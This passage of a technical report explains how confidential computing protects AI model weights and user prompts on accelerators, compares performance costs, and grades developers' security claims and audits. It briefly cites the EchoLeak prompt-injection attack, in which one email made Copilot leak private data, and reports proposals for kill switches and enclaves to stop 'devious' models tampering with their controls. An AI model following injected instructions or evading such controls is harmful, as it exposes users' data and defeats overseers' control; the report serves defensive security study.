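All of these messages pass through the host, so the thief can collect the encrypted model, the challenge, the signed statement and the encrypted key, but can't use them to decrypt the model. Sending yesterday's statement again fails because it contains yesterday's challenge. If the thief changes the program, the signature is still valid but the measurement is wrong. The thief could also imitate the approved program on an ordinary computer and report the right measurement, but couldn't produce a valid signature.

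The checks can't stop a thief who has extracted the signing key from a genuine chip. The thief can sign a statement that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own public key. Both checks then pass, and the key service sends the model's key to the thief. The section on attacks covers how often researchers have extracted such keys.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for this exchange, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The standard is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. It lets developers state in a signed document where their weights may be decrypted, and withdraw access later.

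OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves much less because it runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite test the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A developer would still have to test the hardware it plans to use.

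Security also depends on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the release conditions and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. A developer that runs the service on its own machines avoids this risk, but must build it securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task. The developer can also run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as in effect requiring this third option. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

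### Keeping the host out of accelerator memory

Once the program in the TEE has the key, it decrypts the weights, which must then be moved into the accelerator's memory. Normally the host can read and write that memory directly. A confidential accelerator blocks this access before any unencrypted weights arrive. It also switches off debugging tools and detailed performance counters, because these could reveal what is in the memory.

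With the block in place, the thief's software gets nothing from the accelerator's memory. A thief with a probe on the memory chips could still read the weights, unless the accelerator also encrypts what it stores there. A common method combines each block of data with a pad, a string of random-looking bits:

stored data = plain data ⊕ pad, where pad = AES(key, address, version number)

AES is a standard cipher, and ⊕ combines two bits into 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same pad again restores the data. Each pad is different because it depends on the address and the version number, which goes up with every write.

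Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from changing the stored data, so the accelerator also stores a short authentication code for each block. It computes the code with a secret key and checks it whenever it reads the block. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old code, so some designs add a tree of further codes and keep the top one on the chip. All these codes use memory bandwidth, which inference is often short of. An 8-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the traffic, even without the tree.

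*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do the checks with less overhead. An accelerator reads a neural network's weights in a predictable order, layer by layer, so it can combine the codes of all the blocks in a layer into one. The combined codes are few enough to stay on the chip. Each block's code also covers its position, because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the combined code. However, the accelerator can detect tampering only after it has read the whole layer.

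In simulation, SeDA slowed a server accelerator by less than 1%. A scheme modelled on Intel's SGX, an older protection for ordinary processors, slowed it by 22%, and MGX, a scheme designed for accelerators, slowed it by 11%. With 512-byte blocks instead of 64-byte ones, the slowdown fell to 8.5% for the SGX-style scheme and 4.3% for MGX. A later paper from the same group, by Xuan and colleagues, reports under 1.6% extra energy for memory access, compared with about 31% for the SGX-style scheme.

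These results come from a setup very different from a modern AI server. The simulated chip resembled Google's first TPU and had 20 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while current HBM delivers thousands. The test models were mostly small and old, such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

SeDA also saves encryption hardware by making several pads for each block from a single pad, which it combines with different values derived from the AES key. This method needs more scrutiny. In the basic version, the difference between any given pair of pads, for example the first and second, is the same in every block in memory. An attacker who can guess some of the contents, such as long runs of zeros, could calculate that difference and use it on other blocks. SeDA argues that the method is secure and describes a variant that also mixes in the address and version number, which should remove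 this pattern.

The links between accelerators need encryption as well, since a thief could otherwise tap a cable and read whatever the chips exchange.

### Whose secret, and from whom?

The same hardware can protect the developer's weights from the cloud company, or the user's data from both the developer and the cloud company. The two goals require attestation of different code.

To keep the weights secret, the developer needs to know that the program holding them uses them only to run the model. The developer can write this program itself and keep it small. The many other programs in an AI service have no access to the weights, so they can stay outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and change every week without a new security review.

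A user's prompt passes through more software than the weights do. Anthropic's post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), published alongside the design paper, says that prompts have to be readable on two servers. The first turns the text into tokens and handles most of the request's logic, and the second runs the model. The weights are readable only on the second. Attesting only that server would protect the weights, but users would still have to trust the first not to log their prompts.

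Users also find the code harder to judge. If the developer alone writes, builds and approves the program, users learn from attestation only that the developer's program is running, which they probably believed already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone whose secrets are at stake be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source and compare the results, so that nobody can secretly add anything to the finished program.

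Finally, the user's device has to check the attestation and encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. If the cloud company's front-end servers decrypt the prompt instead, as they do in an ordinary service, the company can read it, even though the weights stay hidden. So even if a service uses confidential computing, a hospital still needs to ask where the service first decrypts patients' records.

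### Two designs for including an accelerator

TEEs were first built for ordinary processors (CPUs), and not every accelerator has one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out two designs.

In the first, the accelerator has **native support**, meaning it can isolate its memory, encrypt its traffic and attest to what it is running. The host can then pass the encrypted weights to the accelerator without being able to read them, and only the accelerator decrypts them. Alternatively, a TEE on the host's CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, but then the weights stay secret only if both the host's TEE and the accelerator's are secure.

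The second design is a **bridge** from a CPU's TEE to an accelerator without one. The hardware or the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) ensures that only the TEE can use the accelerator. Another option is to treat a whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE, which means trusting an entire operating system. Either way, the weights travel unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator, and the paper calls this approach "not airtight".

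In the key-release example, a well-built bridge would still stop the thief if he controlled the host's software but not the hypervisor. But a technician probing the connection could read the weights as they load.

In June 2025, Anthropic described its own way of getting encrypted weights to an accelerator, calling it early research that might never become a product. A small program called a loader runs in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by an automated build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

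Anthropic admits a significant gap in this design. Methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so the company would rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. The design would keep out most intruders and many of Anthropic's own staff, but Anthropic would still have to trust the cloud companies to some extent. It asks chip designers to build in confidential computing, because a root of trust on the accelerator would greatly reduce how much other hardware and software has to be trusted.

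### Nvidia's version

Nvidia sells the best-documented accelerators with native support for confidential computing. It introduced the feature in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. The GPU works with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host's CPU, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypts a whole virtual machine's memory so the hypervisor cannot read it.

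In the example, the protected virtual machine receives the key and decrypts the model. Nvidia's driver then encrypts the weights again, piece by piece, and puts them in memory that the host can read. The GPU collects and decrypts each piece. The thief can copy everything in that memory but gets only encrypted data.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what the system encrypts on Blackwell:

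- data that moves between the CPU and the GPU
- the commands that tell the GPU what to compute
- traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs

The H100 leaves weights unencrypted in HBM. Nvidia relies instead on a hardware barrier around a protected region of memory, and on the difficulty of attaching a probe to memory inside the processor's package. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but they don't measure the overhead of memory encryption, so their paper doesn't settle whether Blackwell encrypts weights in HBM.

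Much of the protection depends on the CPU, because its protected virtual machine holds the unencrypted weights while preparing them for the GPU and continuously handles users' prompts. A thief who breaks the CPU's TEE therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU. The trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold) includes Intel's or AMD's processor, the operating system inside the virtual machine and Nvidia's driver, as well as the GPU.

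### What it costs

In tests, protection reduced throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half, depending largely on the software. In the table, the H100 figures come from Wang and colleagues at Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary, who tested a rented Google Cloud machine. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, who compared the same machine with protection on and off. All the systems used Intel TDX. SGLang is a widely used program for serving models.

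| Model | Set-up | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200, standard SGLang | 64 requests at once | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 B200, standard SGLang | 64 requests at once | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
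| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s, patched SGLang | 32 requests at once | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Two in-house models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% |

(Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for the first two rows because they divide the loss by the slower, protected speed. The table divides it by the normal speed.) On the H100, users also waited 22% longer for the first token with Mistral and 28% longer with Qwen.

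Encrypting the data itself accounts for little of the slowdown on a single GPU. Most of it comes from the commands. Each time the host tells the GPU to start a calculation, the protected command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid checked this with a 9-billion-weight Qwen model that was answering eight requests at once. Producing one token for each request took about 185 commands:

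185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, very close to that prediction. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by sending the commands in bundles. The serving software in this test already bundled some of them, and without any bundling the model lost 48% of its throughput. In a synthetic test, putting every command in one bundle cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

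The 39% loss has a related cause. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, unpatched SGLang waits for the copy to finish. A patch restores the background copying. Nemotron lost little even without the patch because its design never allowed this overlap.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink slows the exchange of data between them, and software can't remove this slowdown entirely. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% of the bandwidth for the group operations that models use, but the speeds in their table imply losses of 16% for one operation (156 against 185 gigabytes per second) and 13% for another (130 against 149). The effect on users depends on what share of their time the GPUs spend exchanging data. For MiniMax on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% with answers of 256 tokens and only a few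 per cent with answers of 2,048 tokens.

Protection also slows loading from 51.6 gigabytes per second per GPU to 3.5. Eight GPUs loading in parallel would take about 36 seconds to load the one-terabyte model instead of 2.4, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for days.

The two studies used different chips, models and software, so they don't show that Blackwell is better than Hopper. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause of their slowdown, and better software might have removed much of it. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that has an interest in reporting low figures, but they note that Nvidia reports similar ones, and they published their bad results too. They didn't measure how long attestation takes. Neither study tested whether the protection works.

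Even a small slowdown is expensive for a large developer. If bought accelerators cost $35 billion per gigawatt, as assumed earlier, a 3% slowdown wastes about $1 billion of hardware per gigawatt, twice the cost of designing a chip. A 15% slowdown wastes more than $5 billion.

### Leaving the CPU out

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a prototype that needs no TEE on the CPU. They changed the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A so that the accelerator is the only trusted component. With this kind of native support, the weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator.

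The encrypted model and the user's encrypted data reach the accelerator through a host that an attacker may fully control, so the host never holds a key or unencrypted data. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory that the computation will use before decrypting anything, and it encrypts the results before restoring that access.

The host still prepares the list of tasks for the accelerator, so a thief could also add a task that copies the weights back to the host. Before it starts, the accelerator checks the whole list and each task's program against what the model's owner approved.

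Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.91% for a model with 125 million weights and 0.028% for one with 8 billion, each with about 2,000 tokens of input. These figures are far lower than most of those for Nvidia, but the models are small, with at most 13 billion weights in the largest one tested. The 910A has only 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion weights. A current model would have to be split over many accelerators with encrypted links between them, and such links cause much of the remaining slowdown on Blackwell.

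The main advantage over Nvidia's design is that there is less to trust, since a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor wouldn't expose the weights. But the accelerator's firmware has to do more of the security work, and the attestation relies on trusting the accelerator's maker alone. Dhar and colleagues think the approach would also suit GPUs and TPUs, because these run lists of tasks in a similar way. They needed no new hardware, so a company that controls its chip's firmware could in principle do the same.

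### What remains exposed

Attestation shows which program is running, not that the program is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the key service will still release the key, because the measurement is correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this problem can remain after the developer fixes the flaw. If the developer forgets to remove the old version from the approved list, an attacker can start that version and have it receive the key. An attacker who breaks into the build server can even add malicious code before anyone takes the measurement.

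Attackers can also misuse legitimate access to get around a TEE that is working as designed. An employee authorized to change the release conditions can approve a program that copies out the weights. Someone who steals a customer's password can use the model as freely as the customer can.

The model's answers also have to leave the protected area to be useful. A competitor can use them for distillation, and an attacker can sometimes get a model to put secrets in them. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without the user doing anything. A TEE would not have prevented this, because the assistant running inside it would still have sent the data out. The risk grows when a model works as an agent, because it sends data to search engines, databases and other tools that are usually outside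 the protected area.

Developers normally train a model outside a TEE, so unencrypted copies of the weights and data can remain on training servers and in backups long after the encrypted version has gone to the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies or training inside a TEE from the start, which would add about 10% to the computing needed for training, by the figures above.

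A cloud company can also switch off a protected server. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the risks its design leaves open, along with application flaws and insecure networks and storage. Some leaks through physical effects also remain. Xuan and colleagues leave out attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals, and Dhar and colleagues exclude all such side channels.

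Developers can add some protection against flawed or misused programs at the point where the weights are decrypted. Anthropic is considering limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold unencrypted weights, and requiring the loader to run a request only if a safety filter has signed it.

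## What security do developers claim for their own chips, and who has checked?

A developer can announce any of these protections without having built them, and can build them without telling anyone. It helps to sort the claims into three grades:

- **Documented feature:** the developer describes the protection as part of a system already in use.
- **Stated aim:** the developer has asked for the protection, planned it or announced it, but has not shown that it delivered it.
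- **Nothing public found:** the developer's published accounts of the chip describe no such protection, although the chip may still have it.

A documented feature is only a claim by the developer, so it also matters whether an outsider has examined it, who paid for the examination, and which parts it covered.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about the security it wants from accelerators than about the security of its own. In May 2024, two years before it unveiled Jalapeño, it published six proposals in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). The first was "trusted computing for AI accelerators", which meant three things:

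1. An accelerator can prove with a signature that it is genuine and unaltered.
2. Weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator.
3. Each accelerator has its own cryptographic identity. A developer can then encrypt weights for particular chips, and a user's device can encrypt a prompt for the chips that will answer it.

OpenAI also explained why weights are harder to protect than other valuable secrets. Cryptocurrency owners can keep their keys on a machine that never connects to the internet, but weights are useful only on machines that answer requests from the internet, or on research machines that many employees use. The company wanted cloud providers to make sure that their own engineers and technicians could not reach its weights. It also proposed research into data centres that could cut themselves off or wipe their data after a break-in.

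OpenAI called confidential computing on GPUs "nascent", noted that the older versions on CPUs had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given". It was also writing as a customer, requesting the three properties for GPUs that other companies made. It stated them as an aim and did not promise to build them into a chip of its own.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, asked for security in hardware again in a September 2025 conference keynote, reported in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. This time he was worried about the models themselves, which he called "really devious". He said that most safety work today is in software and assumes that people can always shut off the hardware. He proposed kill switches in the systems that coordinate AI clusters, sensors in the silicon to detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use,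 and secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) in both CPUs and accelerators to enforce rules on models. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* lists much the same measures.

Some of this hardware could serve both purposes. An enclave that stops a model from tampering with its controls might also stop a thief from reading the weights. A kill switch doesn't protect secrets, though, and the sensors could leak them, as detailed performance counters can. A designer who wants both sensors and secrecy would have to decide who may read the sensors.

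Ho gave his keynote about two months before Jalapeño's tape-out and did not discuss the chip in it. Any of his proposals that were not already in the design almost certainly came too late for the first chip.

An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, comes closer to a plan for OpenAI's own silicon. The hire will "co-architect secure silicon" with OpenAI's chip designers, its firmware engineers, and outside foundries and test facilities. The hiring team works on everything "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation". A company that only bought accelerators would have little need for someone to work with foundries, so OpenAI evidently wants security in chips it designs, though the advertisement shows only that it is looking for someone to do the work.

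The fullest public account of Jalapeño is a talk that Ho and two colleagues gave at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) goes through the talk slide by slide, covering the benchmarks, memory layout, network, programming model and plans for later generations. The article doesn't mention a root of trust, attestation, or encryption of memory or links, and neither do OpenAI's launch post and August test results. Jalapeño itself is therefore graded "nothing public found".

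The chip may still have security protections, since the talk was about speed. A data-centre chip designed in 2025 would probably check its own firmware at start-up. Encryption of memory or links is less certain, because it can reduce the speeds that OpenAI was presenting. ServeTheHome gives the network's speed as 600 gigabytes per second within a group of 128 chips and 200 across 2,048 chips. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI measured its results with encrypted links, or whether the chip can encrypt them at all.

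Separately, OpenAI has said, without giving a date, that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's own device so that not even OpenAI could read them. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes this from a post OpenAI wrote while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times*. Some protected machine would have to decrypt each message before a model could answer it. If ChatGPT is to run on Jalapeño, the plan would seem to need a TEE that includes Jalapeño or a later OpenAI chip.

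### Google's security chips

Google has documented its hardware security in much more detail. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes two roots of trust. The first, Titan, is a separate chip on the circuit board, between the memory that holds the start-up code and the processors that run it. Titan checks the code, and a machine whose code fails can't join Google's production network. Titan can also refuse old versions of the firmware, which stops an attacker from reinstalling one with a known flaw.

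The second, Caliptra, is an open-source design for a root of trust inside the processor's silicon. Google Cloud lists TPUs among the chips Caliptra is intended for, but does not say which generations include it. Someone with physical access can tamper with the slow wires that connect a separate security chip to the processor, but a circuit inside the processor is much harder to reach.

Google designs its machines on the principle that only the chip package can be trusted, and that connectors, cables and circuit boards can't. The threats it lists are an insider stealing a drive, freezing a memory module and carrying it out of the building, or tapping a network cable. Google also says that data within the package are encrypted, but it states this as a general principle for many kinds of chip, not as a specification of the TPU, so it doesn't establish whether weights are encrypted in a TPU's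 HBM. The start-up checks are a documented feature, and they protect secrets indirectly by keeping altered firmware off the machine.

### Private AI Compute

Since November 2025, Google has used TPUs in a service meant to keep users' data secret from Google itself. Private AI Compute runs Gemini in the cloud for phone features that need personal material, such as messages, sound or whatever is on the screen. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and the outside review discussed below describe a request's route:

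1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two outside network companies. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google.
2. A front-end server inside an AMD TEE receives the request and passes it on to another protected server, which chooses a TPU machine.
3. The TPU machine runs Gemini and produces the answer.
4. Further protected servers check the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone.

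Google protects the CPU servers with AMD hardware that encrypts each virtual machine's memory. The TPUs instead run on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", introduced with Trillium, the sixth generation. Nobody can log in to these machines to run commands, they accept only approved software, and their start-up checks rely on Google's Titan security chip. Google describes the result as "comparable to a typical TEE".

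"Comparable" is imprecise. Google lists memory encryption among the system's protections, but the details it gives about encryption concern the AMD servers. It is unclear whether the TPU encrypts its HBM or only prevents anyone from logging in to read it.

The phone also relies heavily on Google's own systems. It holds a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts requests only for servers that have a pass from Borg Prime, the system that manages all of Google's computing jobs. Borg Prime issues the pass after checking the server's attestation. This protects users well against an impostor server, but Google's systems decide which servers are genuine.

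To let outsiders check more, Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before it uses the program. A hash can show that a program is the one in the ledger, but not what the program does. In November 2025 Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the programs, and to pay researchers for finding flaws.

### What NCC Group checked at Google

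Google hired NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, to review the system before launch. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it in 2025, with 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

The architecture phase included the hardened TPU platform, along with everything else. The detailed phase covered the encrypted sessions, the front-end server, the relay, the log of approved programs, crash reports and the rules on outgoing connections. Some of these concern software on the TPU machines, but the consultants did not test the TPU's hardware in this phase. They also left out the AMD platform that protects the CPU servers, the phone apps, and the code of Google's own encryption protocol.

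They reported 11 findings, three of medium severity, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-severity flaws would let an attacker overload the service by filling its memory. The third concerns privacy. A phone proves that it is a genuine device before it sends its request, so an insider who could see the timing of both steps might match the request to the user. This is easiest when few people are using the service. Anderson and colleagues consider timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, because a single employee could try one with little chance of discovery. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes the matching difficult.

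The public report lists all 11 findings as "Reported", so NCC Group did not confirm any fixes. Google said it was working on the two memory problems. It also said it had repaired a verification tool that repeated whatever an attacker typed into it, which could have made a fake result look valid.

In several places the consultants had to rely on Google. They lacked permission to test what happens when a program crashes, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs and showed that no copy of the memory appeared. They did what they call a "light-touch review" of more than 370 outgoing connections, and they did not examine how Google enforces its rules on administrators' access. They recommended testing the system while it runs.

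Overall, Anderson and colleagues found that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could order Borg Prime to approve an altered front-end server that copies every request. As the designer of the TPU, it could also build a leak into the chip. They regard this power as unavoidable, since the maker of the hardware that processes readable data can always get at that data.

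Google promises that the data are not available to anyone but the user, "including Google". The review supports a narrower claim, that a rogue Google administrator can't easily read the data. The narrower claim may matter more to most users, but it would not reassure someone worried about what a government could compel Google to do.

Google presents Private AI Compute as protection for users' data and makes no claim about model weights. The ban on logging in and the limits on outgoing traffic probably also make Gemini's weights harder to steal from these machines. But Gemini runs on many other machines too, and a thief would target the least protected ones.

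### What Google offers its customers

Google Cloud customers who want a confidential accelerator have had to use another company's chips. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), published in June 2026, describes Google Cloud's latest confidential computing products. The only accelerators it names are Nvidia's, from the Hopper and Blackwell generations. Lugani and Narjala also released free software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's device and decrypts it only inside the TEE.

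Google's planned TPU 8tx system would fill this gap. Its AMD host suggests that Google is adapting the Private AI Compute design for sale, with an AMD TEE on the CPU and a hardened TPU beside it, though this is a guess based on the parts list. Google described the system as "coming soon", so its security is still only a stated aim.

### Apple

Apple sends requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to Private Cloud Compute, which it launched in 2024 on servers with its own chips. It set five requirements for the service:

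- The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical barriers enforce the rules, so users don't have to rely on company policy.
- No employee has special access to a running server, even in an emergency.
- An attacker can't single out one user's requests.
- Outsiders can verify that the servers run the software Apple has published.

All five protect users' data. Apple does not present the service as a way to protect its models.

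In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, as described in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Its most demanding features now use Nvidia GPUs, with Intel CPUs and Google's Titan chip. Google Cloud (2026) credits engineers from all four companies. Apple, the company best known for doing confidential inference on its own chips, says that its requirements haven't changed and now also promises the same privacy on this hardware.

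Apple added several protections to make up for the loss of control. It keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Apple can add machines to the ledger, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. A thief who extracted the signing key from one company's chip would still need a key from another company's chip. Apple also puts the service's keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and it regularly restarts the shared software that runs the models.

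Apple gives outside researchers more to inspect than Google does:

- **The programs.** Apple publishes the finished programs that run on its servers, where Google publishes hashes. Researchers can take a program apart and look for flaws, though this is slower than reading source code.
- **Research tools.** Apple provides software for examining the programs.
- **Live servers.** For the Google Cloud version, Apple promises access to working servers in a special research mode, through the programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws.

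Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections for the Nvidia servers over the summer and publish the technical details and the terms for researchers later in the year. Lugani and Narjala add that the software on the host is open source.

Open inspection has an advantage over a commissioned review because Apple doesn't choose who looks or what they look at. But nobody is obliged to look, and researchers who find nothing rarely publish that. Published programs let researchers check what software an Apple server runs, but not what the chip underneath does, so they have to trust Apple's claims about the chip.

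### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, bases its security claims far more on a system called Nitro than on its Trainium accelerators. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts. Nitro cards handle storage and networking on hardware separate from the main processor. A small hypervisor divides the server among customers and has no login for administrators. A security chip checks the firmware.

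AWS's main promise is that its employees have no way to log in to these servers or read customers' data in memory. In a 2024 statement reported by AWSInsider (2024), the company also said that no Amazon employee could access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU, and it named its Trainium and Inferentia chips. The promise covers both training and inference, so it applies to training data, weights and prompts. AWS has also written the promise into its terms of service, which gives customers a contractual claim if the company breaks it.

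Nitro protects Trainium's memory by controlling who can give commands to the server, but that doesn't mean the memory's contents are encrypted. On its confidential computing page, AWS lists memory encryption only for CPUs (its own Graviton2 and later chips, and recent ones from AMD and Intel) and doesn't mention encrypting an accelerator's memory. AWS does say in *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* that it encrypts all traffic on the network that joins Trainium2 servers into large clusters, with no loss of speed.

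AWS (2024) announced plans for an "end-to-end encrypted flow" for Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Customers would be able to send encrypted data all the way to an accelerator, which would process it in isolation even from the customer's own administrators. This would benefit a developer such as Anthropic, which runs Claude on Trainium, because AWS's basic promise for Nitro is to keep out Amazon's staff but not Anthropic's.

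AWS seems to have delivered part of the plan. In 2025 it introduced attestation for whole servers, and *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third-party summary of an AWS talk, reports that the feature works on servers with GPUs and AI accelerators. A customer can have a key released only if the server is running specified software. But a Nitro component on the server signs the attestation, and AWS doesn't claim that the Trainium chip signs anything itself. AWS's confidential computing page doesn't mention the encrypted flow to the accelerator, so that part remains a stated aim.

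NCC Group has reviewed Nitro too, and Wilson says the firm's 2023 architecture review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". An architecture review examines whether a design can do what its makers say, which is different from attacking the finished product. The review came before Trainium2 and attestation for accelerator servers, so it covers neither. Wilson doesn't mention who paid for it or what it left out.

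In 2026 AWS launched the newest part of Nitro, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, together with a mathematical proof that its code does this correctly. The proof is 330,000 lines long, and a computer program checks each step. This is stronger evidence than any review by consultants, who can only report the flaws they happen to find. However, the proof is about that code, and Wilson doesn't claim that it extends to the Trainium chip or its firmware.

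### Meta

Meta designs its own accelerators but uses hardware from other companies for Private Processing, its best-known private AI service. The service lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages, for example to summarise them, while keeping the messages secret from Meta. The auditors' findings refer to AMD's TEE and Nvidia GPUs. The service therefore provides no evidence about the security of Meta's own MTIA chips.

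The audit is still worth examining closely because it shows where a confidential AI service is likely to go wrong. The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on it, presumably at Meta's expense, since the firm lists it among its work for clients. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Most of the high ones concern the checks that are supposed to make the hardware trustworthy:

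- The programs running the models did not verify the Nvidia GPU's attestation. They could have sent messages to a GPU without its protections switched on.
- The system did not make sure that an attestation was fresh, so an attacker might have reused an old one.
- An attestation was not tied to a machine belonging to Meta. An attacker with a compromised AMD server anywhere might have passed it off as one of Meta's.
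- The system did not check the reported version of AMD's firmware against the chip's certificate, so a server with outdated firmware might have posed as an updated one.
- A malicious host could interfere with a protected virtual machine from outside in two ways, through its settings and through the tables that describe its hardware.

The other two high-severity problems made it harder for outsiders to verify the software. Reviewers could not rebuild the system's software and get an identical copy, and the public record of approved programs did not properly separate different kinds of entry.

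All the high-severity findings arose because the service incorrectly used protections that AMD and Nvidia had supplied, not because of defects in the silicon. The list describes the system as the auditors found it in August 2025, and Trail of Bits covers the repairs in its full report. NCC Group also published a review of the WhatsApp summarisation service in its *Reports* in 2025.

The reviews of Meta and Google differed in scope, so their respective counts of 28 and 11 findings don't show that Google's service was safer. NCC Group left AMD's platform out of its review of Google, while several of Trail of Bits' most serious findings at Meta were about the use of that platform. Google may have used it correctly, but the NCC review can't show that.

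### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft said in its 2024 technical account of Maia 100, its first accelerator, that the chip's network protocol supports AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also detects tampering, and recommended it for confidential computing. This encryption would protect weights and data as they pass between chips, but not while they are in a chip's memory. Microsoft also helped found the Caliptra project with Google, AMD and Nvidia, but that doesn't prove that Maia contains a Caliptra root of trust.

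Anthropic has no chip of its own yet, so its claims concern chips that it rents. Its 2025 loader design would keep Claude's weights encrypted until just before they enter the accelerator, but this was early research, so it is a stated aim. The design also depends on the cloud provider's protections, which are Nitro on Trainium and Google's hardware on TPUs. More than a year after Anthropic asked for accelerators with built-in confidential computing, Google announced TPU 8tx, which appears to be the first TPU system offered for that purpose.

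### The claims side by side

The best-documented services are those that protect users' data, probably because phone makers and messaging companies have to persuade the public to hand over personal information. Developers have less reason to explain publicly how they protect their own weights. Amazon is an exception because its customers bring their own models and want to know who can read them.

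| Developer and system | Property claimed | What it protects | Grade | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, accelerators in general | Attestation; weights encrypted until loaded | Weights and user data | Stated aim | Nothing to check yet |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | None in the launch post, test results or reported Hot Chips talk | – | Nothing public found | Visitors checked speed and accuracy only |
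| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Encryption on the user's device | User data | Stated aim | Nothing to check yet |
| Google, TPU machines | Start-up checks by Titan | All three, indirectly | Documented feature | Architecture-level only, within the Private AI Compute review |
| Google, Private AI Compute | No access for Google's staff | User data | Documented feature | NCC Group, hired by Google; no detailed test of TPU hardware |
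| Google, TPU 8tx | Confidential inference | User data; possibly customers' weights | Stated aim | Not yet available |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on its own chips | Data used only for the request; no staff access | User data | Documented feature | Programs open to inspection |
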